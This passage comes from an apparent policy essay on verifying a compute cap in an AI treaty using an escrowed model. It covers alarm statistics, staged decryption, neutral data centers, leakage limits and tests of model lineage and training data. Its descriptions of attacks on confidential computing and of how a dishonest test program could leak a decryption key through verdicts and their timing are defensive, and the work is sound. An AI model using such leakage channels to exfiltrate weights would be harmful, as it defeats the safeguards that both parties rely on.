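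This is a good answer to the problem of the silent accuser, but the alarm is hard to set. If it is too sensitive, inspectors will waste time on false alarms, and if it isn't sensitive enough, State A can learn the threshold and stay just below it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration for later work. They propose that an alarm automatically trigger an inspection, and a false alarm would do much less damage that way than if it automatically opened the escrow.

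### How many alarms would be false

Suppose that states declare 100 large training runs a year and that 1 percent of them violate the cap. A test detects 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of legal runs. Nobody has measured these rates for a real monitoring system, but they would be respectable for a new one. In an average year:

True alarms: 1 x 0.90 = 0.90

False alarms: 99 x 0.05 = 4.95

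Share of alarms that are true: 0.90 / (0.90 + 4.95) = 15%

If every alarm opened a deposit, the treaty would expose about five models from legal runs each year to catch slightly less than one from an illegal run. Legal runs outnumber illegal ones 99 to 1, so even a test with a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Now suppose that inspectors apply a second test, equally accurate, to the runs that fail the first, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes of the first test:

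True alarms: 0.90 x 0.90 = 0.81

False alarms: 4.95 x 0.05 = 0.25

Share of alarms that are true: 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.25) = 77%

The treaty would then expose an innocent model about once every four years, but it would catch 81 percent of violations instead of 90 percent.

| Condition for an alarm | Violations caught | Legal runs flagged per year | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90% | 5.0 | 15% |
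| Either of two independent tests | 99% | 9.7 | 9% |
| Both of two independent tests | 81% | 0.25 | 77% |
| Both tests, when the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 81% | 2.5 | 25% |

The last row shows why independence matters. Satellite images of a data center's cooling system and its electricity bills both measure power. If State A used the site to serve customers after finishing training M, both tests would give the same false alarm. Chip logs or interviews with staff would be a better second test, because they can distinguish training from other work.

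The share of alarms that are true also depends on how common cheating is. If 10 percent of runs broke the cap, two thirds of the alarms from a single test would be true, but if only one run in 1,000 did, fewer than 2 percent would be. The better a treaty deters violations, the less likely an alarm is to be true. Panda warns against building verification around the worst case. Doing so would do the most harm here, because a government that treats every alarm as proof would be wrong 85 percent of the time in the original example.

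An alarm from one test is therefore a good reason to question State A or visit its data center, but not to decrypt M.

### Why a program can't decide

Some scholars have hoped to take the decision away from people altogether by using smart contracts, which are programs that pay out when certain conditions are met. These programs run on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. In 2020 the political scientist Bernhard Reinsberg argued that states could use smart contracts to enforce agreements automatically. Lehmann (2025), in *Smart treaties*, tests the idea with two hypothetical nations close to war. Each puts money into a smart contract, and if one attacks, the program pays the attacker's deposit to the victim.

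The program can read only what is on the blockchain, so when Nation A reports an attack and Nation B denies it, the program needs an outside source to establish what happened. Reinsberg suggested two ways to provide this without a human arbiter, but Lehmann rejects both.

The first is a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so the price reflects how likely traders think the event is. But an ordinary prediction market also needs a trusted person to declare the result. If the market's own final price decides the result instead, nothing ties that price to what actually happened, and a rich trader could push it up and trigger a penalty.

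The second is a network of sensors that report directly to the program. Lehmann accepts that this is technically possible. But a broken sensor could trigger a payment, and whoever runs the sensors or can tamper with them becomes the arbiter in practice.

A program also depends on the private key that the arbiter uses to report violations. If the arbiter loses the key, the program can never act, and a hacker who steals it can send the money to either side. Lehmann concludes that a smart treaty would be an escrow account with extra problems, and that its main advantage would be keeping the money outside every country's jurisdiction.

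The objections are stronger for M. Money that a program pays by mistake still exists, and the recipient can return it. Everything in an ordinary smart contract is also public, so the program couldn't hold a share of M's key without revealing it. Software can still handle tasks around the decision that require no judgment. It can record when a report arrived, count the days of a grace period and notify both states when a deadline passes.

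### A release on a third state's word

States have used escrow with a human arbiter. Lehmann considers the Algiers Accords of 1981 one of the two best precedents for a smart treaty. Iranian militants had held 52 Americans hostage since November 1979, and the United States had frozen Iran's assets. Neither government would act first, so they used Algeria as an intermediary:

1. The United States moved almost $8 billion of the frozen assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank.
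2. The central bank confirmed to both governments that the money had arrived.
3. Iran let the hostages leave, on Algerian aircraft.
4. Algeria certified that all 52 had safely left Iran.
5. On the strength of that certificate, the central bank told the Bank of England to release the money. Much of it went to repay Iran's bank loans, and Iran received less than $3 billion directly.

The trigger worked because it was a single fact that Algeria could observe for itself. Algeria didn't have to decide whether Iran had acted lawfully or who owed what to whom. The two governments left those questions to a nine-member tribunal in The Hague, with three members chosen by each side and three from other countries. The tribunal was still working on those disputes decades later.

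Lehmann's other precedent is the money that Libya deposited in Switzerland in 2003 for the families of the 270 people killed in the bombing of Pan Am flight 103. Libya tied one installment to the United Nations lifting its sanctions, and others to the United States lifting its own and taking Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Whether these conditions had been met was also public knowledge.

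"State A broke the cap" isn't a fact of this kind, since the items are opened to find out whether it is true. But the treaty can still make the final trigger simple. The council weighs the evidence and votes, and its chair then signs a certificate that lists the items to open and the vote count. The key holders check only that the certificate is genuine and that the vote met the required number. They don't reconsider the accusation, so they can't split over it as governments did over snapback. The chair needs a deputy and a way to sign on paper, so that one lost key can't keep M sealed.

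### Opening in stages

The test-ban treaty also splits the decision about an inspection into stages. Inspectors must begin with the least intrusive methods that will work. After 25 days they report to the council, and the inspection continues unless a majority votes to end it. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a majority in favor, and so does extending the inspection beyond 60 days. If the inspectors recommend stopping, two thirds of the council must vote to keep them there. Steps that do little harm go ahead unless the council votes to stop them (a red light), while more intrusive steps need a vote in favor (a green light).

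M's deposit suits this approach because its parts have separate keys. Suppose the council has 15 members besides State A and State B. Five usually side with State A, five with State B, and five with neither.

| Stage | What opens | Rule | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, but State A must answer questions within ten days | Any alarm or request | A stated reason for suspicion |
| 2 | Logs of chip use and power | Opens unless 12 members object | State A's answer doesn't resolve the suspicion, or an automatic trigger has occurred |
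| 3 | Code, data and checkpoints for a sample of the training | 8 votes in favor | A second, independent test points to a violation |
| 4 | The final weights and anything else in the deposit | 9 votes in favor | The sample leaves a specific question that only these can answer |

At stage 2, State A's friends and all the neutral members together have only ten votes, so they can't keep the logs sealed. This solves the patron problem at the stage where the stakes are lowest. An alarm can start the process, so no government has to make the accusation. State B needs the votes of three of the five neutral members at stage 3 and four at stage 4. The stage 4 threshold of nine votes out of 15 is about the same proportion as the test-ban treaty's 30 out of 51. Requiring 12 votes in favor would mean winning over all the neutral members and two of State A's friends, which would in effect give State A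 a veto.

State B's accusation would move through the stages like this. State B presents the electricity bills showing 45 gigawatt-hours, and State A answers that the chips spent six weeks serving customers after they finished training M. Inspectors visit the data center but can't confirm this, because the operator has since replaced the chips. The council then authorizes opening the logs. If they show six weeks of ordinary customer traffic, the matter ends without anyone having seen M. If they show training for all 11 weeks, State B has met its second test and can ask for the checkpoints.

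The council can take its time. The chemical and nuclear test deadlines are short because the evidence disappears. FAS's commentary mentions traces of a nuclear explosion that last only briefly, and test-ban inspectors must reach the border within six days of a request. A sealed file doesn't decay. If the council has 14 days for each vote and the holders give 30 days' notice before each opening, a dispute that went through every stage would take:

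10 + 3 x (14 + 30) = 142 days

This doesn't include the time for the examinations. State B would wait nearly five months, during which State A could keep using M, but opening the deposit wouldn't stop that anyway. Inspections of the data center are more urgent because somebody could erase logs or move chips within hours. The treaty should therefore set deadlines in hours for inspections and in weeks for opening deposits.

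### Repeated challenges, penalties and appeals

State B could try to wear the council down with repeated unfounded requests. If each has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 40 percent (1 - 0.95^10 = 0.40). Even failed requests would force State A to keep answering questions about its best model.

A quota is the simplest limit. According to War on the Rocks, in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to accept three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments at the time couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept rather than a calculation. This gap and other disagreements prevented a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. For M, State B might get two requests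 a year that go beyond stage 1. In the example above, only about one alarm a year survives two tests across the whole treaty, so two requests would usually be enough. A rule against repeating a request without new evidence would also help.

Penalties for abusive requests are harder to set. After a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, considers whether the accuser should pay some of the costs. The test-ban treaty goes further. If a request is frivolous or abusive, its council can charge the accuser for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, or suspend its right to sit on the council. A great power could easily afford the charge, so the suspensions are the main deterrent.

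The penalties must apply only to bad faith. Even after two independent tests, nearly one alarm in four is false, so an honest accuser will sometimes be wrong. If State B lost its rights every time an examination cleared State A, it would stop making requests, and the escrow would go unused, like challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. State B should be barred from making requests for several years if there is proof that it invented its evidence or hid evidence that explained the anomaly.

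State A needs a chance to appeal before each opening, because winning afterward would be worth little. M's treaty could have three standing judges, none of them from State A, State B or a key holder's country, who must rule within the 30-day notice period. The test-ban treaty is a poor model because its members can take a dispute over its meaning to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree, and that process could take longer than the inspection itself.

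State A could object only that the request fell outside the treaty, that the council hadn't followed the voting rule, that the evidence was forged, or that a less intrusive step would answer the question. The judges wouldn't retry the accusation. Two judges could issue a ruling, so the absence of one couldn't delay the case. If the judges still missed the deadline, the logs and the sample would open on schedule, but the final weights would stay sealed until the judges ruled or were replaced by the council.

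## Examining an opened deposit without giving the model away

State A has lost its appeal, and the council has voted to open the records for 20 of M's 1,000 training segments. Even this small sample is very sensitive, because each segment begins and ends with a checkpoint, and a checkpoint from the last week of training is nearly as useful as the finished model. State B has to get its answer from these records without getting a copy of any checkpoint.

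### The opening, step by step

1. The council's chair sends the signed certificate to both states, the custodian and the five key holders, which starts the 30-day notice period. Meanwhile, engineers from both states inspect the building and its computers, and the examiners list the tests they want to run.
2. The custodian delivers the encrypted drives for the 20 segments. A checkpoint with its optimizer records takes up about 6 terabytes, so 40 checkpoints come to 240 terabytes. Both states check the seals before anyone connects a drive.
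3. At least three key holders provide their shares, but only for the parts of the deposit listed on the certificate. They encrypt the shares so that one particular computer in the building can read them, as Harack and colleagues suggest for delivering keys.
4. That computer combines the shares and decrypts one segment at a time, in a room with no outside connection. A segment's two checkpoints need 12 terabytes, and the 1,000 H100s in the room have 80 terabytes of memory between them.
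5. The computer hashes each decrypted file and compares the result with the commitments State A published before the sealing. If a file doesn't match, the examiners report the mismatch and don't test the file.
6. The chips repeat the 20 segments, which takes almost 12 days, and run any other approved tests.
7. The examiners release a signed list of verdicts.
8. While each segment is still readable, the computer encrypts it again with a new key, confirms that the key works, and divides it into new shares. The custodian then destroys the old encrypted copies at both storage sites, in case somebody learned the old keys during the examination.
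9. After the last segment, both states supply random numbers until they have filled the computers' memory, then read the numbers back. A machine that returns all of them correctly has no room left for M. Technicians shred any drive that held readable data.

Wiping the equipment as the last step can't reveal a memory chip that nobody knew was there, so inspecting the equipment before the opening matters more.

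### Who is present and what they can refuse

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the inspection team can't include anyone from the accusing or accused state and must be as small as the job allows. The accuser may send an observer if the accused agrees, and the inspectors note any refusal in their final report. M's examination could use similar rules, except that both states need observers to watch the equipment throughout.

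| Who | Role | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners from neutral countries | Run the tests and sign the verdicts | To sign a verdict they consider unsound |
| State A's observers | Watch the machines and exits | Any single test, with a recorded reason |
| State B's observers | Watch the machines and exits | The building or equipment, before decryption |
| Custodian | Controls the drives and doors | Entry or exit by any person or device not on the agreed list |
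| Key holders | Provide their shares, then leave | Nothing, if the certificate is valid |

State A can refuse a test but can't stop the opening. Neither state's observers see any of M's data.

Harack and colleagues expect that each side might also want the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building on its own authority, in case of a raid. State A could abuse this right to interrupt a test that M was about to fail. But the custodian's encrypted drives would survive, so the examiners could start again. The treaty should treat a second wipe without evidence of an attack as a refusal to cooperate.

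### A data center under joint control

The building is modeled on what Harack and colleagues call a neutral mutually verified data center. A neutral country or an international institution runs it, and both states help to build, guard and monitor it. In normal operation, nothing goes in or out unless both states agree. The states inspect all the hardware, then surround it with tamper-evident seals, cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors. These would detect tampering but wouldn't show what the machines were computing.

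The computers use confidential computing, which relies on trusted execution environments, the protected areas built into some recent chips, including the H100. A test would work as follows:

1. Both states read the test program and approve it.
2. The weights and State B's test questions enter the protected area in encrypted form.
3. The program decrypts them there, runs the test and releases only the result.

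State A can't prepare M for questions it never sees, and State B never sees the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing anything else, could in theory make the building unnecessary, but they are still too slow for a model as large as M.

Harack and colleagues think construction of such a center could plausibly start at once. At 2025 prices, the 1,000 chips for M's examination would cost about $31 million. With several centers in different countries, the states could repeat a disputed test, and no host could win concessions by threatening to shut its center down. Larger centers could also train models, and examiners could then check those models without moving them. The computers each state placed there would also serve as collateral.

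### Location, air gaps and physical attack

Harack and colleagues say a neutral host seems to be one of the best options, but they don't claim that it solves the problem. Any host can seize the building by force, whatever immunity it has promised, and can watch the people, equipment and signals that pass through. Moving the center to State A's territory would reassure State A but make State B worry that State A could manipulate the results.

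Harack and colleagues also say it is unclear how anyone could reliably verify an air-gapped center, meaning one whose computers are completely isolated from outside networks. Removing the cables is easy, but electronic equipment also gives off radio waves and sound that a spy could use to carry data. Isolation also makes monitoring harder, because any line that carries the sensors' reports out of the building could carry M's weights too. A center with a few outgoing signals, all controlled by both states, may be easier to check. For M, the observers could watch the sensors from inside the building and send out one all-clear signal a day.

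Physical attack is the most serious of the three. Somebody who can touch a chip may be able to defeat confidential computing. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that measuring a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can reveal data even with the protection switched on. A few months after their report came out, American researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems using a device that costs less than $1,000 and sits between a server's processor and its memory. Advanced chips are also so complex that nobody can check one for hidden circuits without destroying it.

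Harack and colleagues know of no published solution to these security problems that is robust enough, and of no civilian AI data center that could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. They consider the feasibility of a neutral center crucial to the future of AI verification. M's examination is easier to secure than a center that operates all year, because readable weights are in the building for less than two weeks and observers can guard the machines the whole time. But a spy could plant a device months earlier, so the two states should choose the chips at random from a much larger stock shortly before the opening.

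### Human assessors as a last resort

If an automated test gives an unclear result, or State B does not believe the result, Harack and colleagues would let human assessors examine parts of the material inside the building, provided the depositing party agrees to what they will see. Each judgment would leave the building as a single bit, yes or no. The assessors might even signal it with a flag visible from far outside. Microsoft and Huawei already allow something similar by letting governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms.

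Assessors will remember what they saw, and their memories can't be wiped like a computer's, so Harack and colleagues suggest restricting them afterward. A moderate version would ban assessors from working for any government or leading AI company for several years. An extreme version would have them live and work for years in isolated places that the depositing party had checked. Harack and colleagues think the extreme version would be unworkable in most cases but might be worth it to save an important agreement from collapse. Assessors could see the most sensitive material at the start of their service and do less sensitive work while the restrictions lasted.

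People also can't learn much by reading a file of a trillion numbers, and Harack and colleagues doubt that assessors would find anything in a large model that their software had missed. M's assessors would be more useful for reading a disputed part of the training code, which is short enough to understand.

### Managed access

Inspectors looking for nerve agents in a chemical plant could also discover how the company makes a profitable drug. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through managed access, in which the inspectors and the inspected state negotiate what the inspectors will see. The state must allow as much access as it can. It may act to protect national security, but not to hide a violation. Inspectors start with the least intrusive methods, as they do under the test-ban treaty. They may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

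Most of the convention's methods have a counterpart for weights.

| In a chemical plant | For Model M |
|---|---|
| Staff shroud equipment and log off computers | Only the approved program reads the weights, and State A keeps unrelated files encrypted |
| Tests of a sample show only whether banned chemicals are present | The program reports only whether a segment passed |
| Inspectors choose a set number of buildings to enter | State B chooses 20 segments at random |
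| Only one inspector enters a sensitive area | One assessor reads a sensitive part of the code |
| Staff lift part of a shroud, or inspectors look in from the doorway | State A reveals one record and proves with hashes that it belongs to the deposit |

M's weights can't be covered during an inspection the way a sensitive piece of equipment can, because they are also the evidence. A program therefore has to read all of the weights without the examiners seeing any of them. If the program or the chips it runs on are faulty, nothing else keeps the weights secret.

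A state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. For example, State A may refuse to let an assessor read the part of the code that adjusts the weights, because it contains a valuable discovery. Its objection may be genuine, but State B suspects that this part performs more operations than State A declared. State A would have to offer an alternative, such as running the code on the trusted cluster while a program counts the operations. If it offers nothing, the examiners should say so in their report.

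### How much a report gives away

The amount of information in an answer depends on how many answers were possible. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and less if the answer was predictable. If M was 95 percent likely to pass a test, the verdict carries about 0.29 bits on average.

Written answers carry far more. Suppose State B could put 1,000 questions to M and read answers of 500 tokens each, and that M chooses each token from a vocabulary of 131,072. It takes 17 bits to identify one token, so the answers could contain up to:

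1,000 x 500 x 17 = 8.5 million bits, or about 1 megabyte

For each token, M also calculates a score for every word or piece of a word it could have output. At two bytes per score, all the scores would take up 131 gigabytes.

| What leaves the building | Maximum size | Share of M's 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 1 bit | One part in 16 trillion |
| 40 verdicts | 5 bytes | One part in 400 billion |
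| 1,000 written answers | 1 megabyte | About one part in 2 million |
| The same answers with all their scores | 131 gigabytes | 6.6 percent |
| A copy | 2 terabytes | Everything |

These sizes can understate the damage, because State B would choose the questions. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model on 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model, and used a simple method to make it reason for longer. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics. Scores can also reveal parts of the model itself. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models with less than $20 of queries.

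Even yes-or-no verdicts are dangerous in large numbers. M's weights are too large to leak one bit at a time, but a key to them is only 256 bits long. A dishonest test program with access to the key could leak it in 256 verdicts, and anyone with a copy of the encrypted file could then open it. The timing of a verdict can also carry information. If the program can choose the minute of the day when a verdict appears, that choice carries up to 10.5 bits, so 25 verdicts would be enough to leak the key.

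The two states can prevent this by decrypting M on one computer and testing it on others that never receive the key. They should also limit the examination to 40 verdicts and release them together at a fixed time. Even if every verdict leaked one bit of the key, 216 bits would remain unknown.

The examiners' report should therefore contain only:

- which files matched their commitments
- the verdict on each approved test
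- which tests State A refused, with its reasons
- whether State A cooperated

The report should leave out M's answers, the detailed measurements behind the verdicts, and any opinion of how good the model is. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* likewise report both their findings and how much access and cooperation they received. Their report goes to every member, and a report on M could too if it is this short.

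These limits belong in the treaty itself, so the council can't relax them during a dispute. The chemical convention puts its confidentiality rules in an annex that is as binding as its main articles, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

### Narrow tests and open-ended ones

A narrow test is limited to one question that both states agreed on in advance, such as whether repeating a training segment leads to the recorded checkpoint. This protects State A because both sides know exactly what the answer can reveal. A skeptical State B will point out that State A has also had time to prepare, and would rather explore the deposit and follow up anything odd it finds.

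*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues for giving examiners more than black-box access, which limits them to a model's inputs and outputs. It compares black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. With grey-box access, examiners also see some of the model's internal activity and can look for hidden triggers that change its behavior. With what the paper calls "de facto white-box" access, they can run any process on the model but can't copy its weights. Full white-box access removes that restriction. For security, the paper favors examinations on the developer's premises, but it considers them infeasible at present. It warns that remote examinations are vulnerable to theft and manipulation.

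The neutral data center could provide de facto white-box access, but some tests could still reveal secrets. Harack and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model recognizes a particular military camouflage pattern. The result is a single bit, but it might expose a weakness in the depositing party's armed forces. A series of tests for particular training methods could also reveal how State A's developer builds its models.

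State A can refuse such tests, but only if it knows what they do. State B wants to keep its questions secret, and Harack and colleagues don't claim to have solved this conflict. They suggest several partial remedies:

- Assessors from neutral countries could examine the secret tests.
- Public programs could check whether a test does what its author claims.
- Examiners could replace a test's secret questions with public ones. If the test then behaves very differently, its description may be false.

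Neutral assessors look like the best choice for M. A set of test questions is small enough for a person to read, and an assessor who reads State B's questions learns nothing about M. State B would publish a hash of its questions before the decryption, so it couldn't change them after the assessors approved them.

Since the dispute is about training compute, most of the 40 verdicts should come from narrow tests. The 20 repeated segments use half of them, and agreed checks of the code and data could use another 10. State B could use the last 10 for secret tests, as long as the assessors confirm that each one is relevant to the amount of training. State A could refuse a test, but the report would record the refusal and the assessors' view that the test was legitimate. If State B wants to explore further, it has to tell the council what question the extra tests would answer and ask it to open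 the final weights.

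## What opened weights can and cannot prove

How much the examiners can learn from opened weights depends on the accusation. They can count M's parameters exactly, for example, but no test of the weights reveals how many operations produced them.

| Accusation | What the weights can establish | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| M isn't the model State A deploys | Whether the sealed copy reproduces M's recorded answers | Strong |
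| M is larger than declared | The number of parameters | Conclusive |
| M derives from another model | Whether two sets of weights share an origin | Strong for copied weights, weak for imitation |
| M trained on forbidden data | Whether M finds certain texts unusually easy to predict | Usually weak |
| M has a forbidden ability | Whether M can do the task under test | Strong if it succeeds, weak if it fails |
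| M's training exceeded the cap | The parameter count, which is only half of the calculation | Weak without records |

The two states agreed to use M's deposit only for the question about the cap, but the other tests are relevant to that question too. If the sealed model isn't the one in use, or if State A built it on top of an older model, a calculation based on the declared run uses the wrong facts.

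### Whether it is the deployed model

State A's customers might be using one model while another sits in the vault. The examiners can check by repeating the comparison of recorded answers that was done before the sealing, using the same random seeds. Again, an honest copy won't match every time. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with no randomness in its choice of words, and gave 80 different answers. This happens partly because rounding errors vary with how busy the server is.

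*DiFR* ran three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on different chips and software to measure how much honest copies disagree, and found that they agreed on more than 98 percent of tokens. It then introduced deliberate errors and checked whether its test could detect them at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The test needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtle error, in which some of the model's intermediate values were stored less precisely. When the two sides used different types of chip, the test missed the two smallest errors in one of the models.

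The experiments didn't cover a copy with a few days of extra training, which would probably be harder to detect than an entirely different model. The examiners should compare tens of thousands of tokens on the type of chip that State A's service uses.

If State A hasn't kept the seeds, State B can still compare statistical patterns in the models' answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies a model from how often it gives each possible one-token answer. In 165 comparisons of a model with itself and 27,060 with a different model, the test missed 7.3 percent of the true matches and reported false matches at the same rate, when set to make the two error rates equal. The test also couldn't distinguish a model that the company Writer sold as its own from one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, though there may be an innocent explanation. The error rate is low enough to justify questioning State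 A about a result, but too high to settle whether two models are the same.

### Whether it is larger than declared

A program can count M's weights in seconds from the dimensions of its weight matrices, and the examiners need to release only the total. File size alone could be misleading, because 2 terabytes can hold 1 trillion weights at 2 bytes each or 4 trillion at half a byte, so the program must also check the number format.

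The code also shows whether M is dense. If the code sends each token to only a few parts of the network, M is sparse, and its training compute must be calculated differently. Neither check can show that State A's public service relies on M alone, since a service can combine several models.

### Whether it derives from another model

State B might accuse State A of building M from stolen weights. It might also suspect that M began as an older State A model whose training had already used 6 x 10^25 operations. M's declared run would then bring the total to 1.1 x 10^26, above the cap, even if every record of that run was accurate.

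Lineage tests, which check whether one model is a modified copy of another, use the random numbers that a model starts from. Each layer of a network contains many small processing units in an arbitrary order. The units in a modified copy tend to match the original's position by position, but there is no reason for this to happen when two developers train separately. With only ten units, the chance that unrelated models would match in the same order is 1 in 3.6 million, and real layers have thousands of units.

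In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test with an exact p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the models were unrelated. They compared 21 models in 210 pairs and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had trained on another 750 billion tokens, starting from Llama 2's weights. A cheat could defeat this test by shuffling the units afterward, so they also designed a second test that lines up the units before comparing them. The second test doesn't give exact p-values, but it reliably separated related from unrelated models in their experiments.

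In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) test whether two models are related by comparing the tables that turn each token into a list of numbers. They find the rotation that best maps one table onto the other. This rotation is essentially random for unrelated models, but for related ones it leaves the columns nearly in place or only reorders them. The method made no errors on a public benchmark. It still found the match after noise as large as the weights themselves was added to hide the origin, although that noise lowered one model's score on a multiple-choice exam from 50 percent to 27 percent, close to guessing.

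A method can score perfectly on a small benchmark and still make errors on other cases. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, report no false positives among 107 unrelated pairs, and they stress that this shows only an absence of errors at this scale. Even if the true false-positive rate were 2.8 percent, a test of 107 unrelated pairs would produce no false positives about one time in 20.

If State B thinks M is a copy of its own model, it has to supply that model for comparison, but it will be as reluctant as State A to expose its weights. It could supply only part of them, such as the token table. A table with 131,072 rows and 16,384 columns would take up about 4.3 gigabytes, or 0.2 percent of a 2-terabyte model.

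### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving Pangu Pro MoE, a sparse model with 72 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model with 14 billion. The group claimed that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer expands a finished dense model into a sparse one and continues training it.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the weights vary in four matrices in every layer, which gives each model four curves across its layers. They calculated how closely the curves of different models rise and fall together. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match. Most pairs among the 12 models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. Models with a documented common origin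 had very similar curves, including one that Alibaba itself had upcycled.

Huawei's research lab denied the accusation the next day, saying that it hadn't based the model on further training of another manufacturer's, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that the analysis had disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, though an archived copy remained. The accusers also pointed to the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese outlet TMTPost. That notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some code, but a developer can reuse code without reusing weights.

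Later tests of HonestAGI's method had mixed results. When Zhang and Goldstein ran it on their benchmark, it identified 99.2 percent of related models at a false positive rate of 1 percent. But Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) found in *Who Built This Model?* that its scores for independently trained models overlapped substantially with those for models of different sizes from the same series. Neighboring layers tend to have similar values, which makes the curves smooth, and two smooth curves can correlate well by chance. Readers also couldn't tell from the correlation of 0.927 alone how often independently trained models would score as high.

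Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu among models of unclear origin. The correlation was a good reason to investigate Huawei, but it didn't prove the accusation. Early checkpoints could have provided much stronger evidence. A neutral examiner could have run a lineage test on Pangu's first checkpoint to see whether training began from random numbers, as it does for a model trained from scratch, or from Qwen's weights. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis while the press was covering the dispute.

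M's examiners would have those checkpoints. They should always include the first training segment in their sample and compare its starting weights with State A's earlier models. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) suggests another check. In its experiments, models kept a fingerprint of their random starting weights throughout training, and two models with different starting weights didn't match even when trained on the same data in the same order. If State A reveals the seed it says it used, the examiners can test whether the finished M was trained from the starting weights that seed produces.

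### When one model imitates another

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student can acquire many of the teacher's abilities without any of its weights. Zhu and colleagues count a student as independent of its teacher if its training starts from its own random weights. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method that compares weights can detect distillation.

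Comparing outputs can reveal more, but the results so far are uneven. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared how 13 models begin their answers and couldn't clearly separate students of the Chinese model DeepSeek (models trained on its outputs) from other Chinese models (p = 0.13). Two Qwen3 models that weren't among the known students chose the same first token as DeepSeek 86 percent of the time, slightly more often than any known student. Models can resemble each other because they learned from similar data, so similar outputs are weak evidence of copying.

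Detection works better if the developer watermarked the teacher by adding a faint statistical pattern to its choice of words. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tested 1,200 students of a watermarked teacher. At a threshold that would wrongly flag about one in 1,000 models that weren't trained on the teacher, its method detected 45 percent of the students, compared with 1.3 percent for an earlier method. In tests with several teachers and a threshold of one in 20, it detected at least 96 percent. State B could use this method to learn whether M was trained on the outputs of State B's own watermarked model. If the teacher was a secret State A model, only State A would know whether it had a watermark.

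If a deposit were opened, examiners could combine a student's weights with queries to the suspected teacher. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, 2025) designed a test for this situation that improved considerably on earlier methods, but they tried it only on models that classify or generate images.

### Whether it used forbidden data

Suppose the treaty bans training on a restricted biological database. The examiners would first search the training data in the deposit, which is much easier than looking for traces in the weights. They would need the weights if they suspected that State A had removed the database from its records before sealing them.

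Tests for such traces rely on membership inference. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) explains that a model makes smaller errors when it predicts text it has trained on. The examiners measure M's error on each entry in the database and compare it with M's error on similar text it has never seen.

The difference is usually tiny for large models, which train on most of their text only once. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tried five such methods on open models with up to 12 billion parameters and known training data. In most settings the methods barely did better than guessing. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) found existing methods ineffective at recognizing text that a student model had learned from its teacher model. Its own method did better, but was weaker on the ordinary data that makes up most of a model's training.

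A weak signal can add up over a whole database. Suppose M's error is lower for a random database entry than for a random unseen text 52 percent of the time, when 50 percent would mean no signal. With about 6,400 texts of each kind, and errors that follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the expected one only about once in 30,000 comparisons.

This calculation assumes that the two sets differ only in whether M was trained on them. If the unseen texts are newer or harder, M will make larger errors on them even if State A is innocent. In 2024 Jie Zhang and colleagues argued that most membership tests can't prove a model was trained on the disputed data, because nobody can train a second copy without that data for comparison.

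They suggested planting random text in advance. The database's owner creates a million random strings, adds one of them to the database and keeps the rest secret. If M was not trained on the database, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that it will assign the planted string a higher probability than all the others. A lower ranking would prove little, because M might have been trained on the string only once, without any measurable effect. It is too late to prepare this test for M, but the states could use it for M's successor.

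A long passage that M reproduces word for word is also strong evidence, provided the passage doesn't appear elsewhere in the training data. Even then, the examiners would know only that M was trained on that passage, not how much of the database State A used.

### Whether it has a forbidden ability

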